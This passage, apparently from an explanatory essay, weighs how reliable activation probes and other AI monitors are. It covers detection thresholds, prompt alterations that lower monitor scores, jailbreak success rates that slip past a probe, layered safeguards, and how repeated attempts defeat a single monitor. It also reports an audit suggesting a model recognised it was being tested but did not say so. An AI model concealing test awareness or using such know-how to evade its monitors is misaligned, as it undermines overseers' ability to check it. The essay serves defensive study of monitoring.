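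Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms. When Alfano and colleagues moved from a setting meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations to one meant to flag 5%, the share of harmful passages detected rose from 65.0% to 93.1%, and the share of harmless conversations flagged rose from 1.0% to 5.4%. A lower threshold also protects against altered prompts, but only if the alteration reduces the score by no more than the threshold was lowered. If altering a prompt can lower its score by 3, a monitor that would normally flag scores above 2 has to flag everything above −1 to catch the same prompts, and many harmless prompts may score in that range.

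Reporting worst-case results beside average ones shows how fragile a monitor is, though it doesn't make the monitor less fragile. The Gemini window probe had an overall error of 2.64%, even though it missed 42.5% of disguised attacks. The overall figure is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. This weighting is sensible when choosing a probe for a service whose users are nearly all harmless, but the resulting figure is a poor measure of how the probe handles someone trying to avoid it.

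Alfano and colleagues report both average and worst-case results for a set of attacks that Gray Swan had recorded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% would have succeeded without being flagged. The attacks had 88 harmful goals. Without the probe, at least one attempt succeeded for 77 of them, and with it, at least one would still have succeeded unflagged for 16. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test attacks against it might do better. A worst-case score is only the worst that the testers found, and finding it takes a lot of skilled work.

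### Which uses can tolerate fragility

A fragile feature can still be useful for generating hypotheses. A researcher who notices that an SAE latent labelled "deception" is active during an ordinary conversation has something to investigate. The researcher can test the lead by changing the text or the model's activity, and loses some time if it is wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that poor results for SAE probes matter little to people who only want SAEs to discover features they had not thought to look for.

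Auditing after the fact is also fairly tolerant of fragile features, because auditors have time to check one method against another. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe another model's activity in words. Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases they suggested that the model had recognised it was being tested but did not say so, and the group corroborated the findings with independent methods. Those checks would probably have caught a fragile description that suggested something false.

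If changing the wording of a conversation can switch off the features an auditor relies on, the absence of active features is weak evidence that the conversation was harmless, especially if its author had something to hide. Auditors can partly make up for this by also reading a random sample of unflagged conversations.

A probe can also serve as one of several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, below an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one safeguard, along with training models to behave well, confining them to isolated test environments and blocking some outputs. A probe's failure to flag a problem does less harm when another safeguard that doesn't depend on the probe can still catch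 it.

A fragile monitor is least suitable as the only safeguard, because nothing else can catch what it misses and people can keep trying. If a monitor flags 90% of altered requests, which would be a very good result, and blocks those requests but takes no further action, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending the account after the first flag would reduce that chance to 10%, unless the person can open another account or test the requests elsewhere first.
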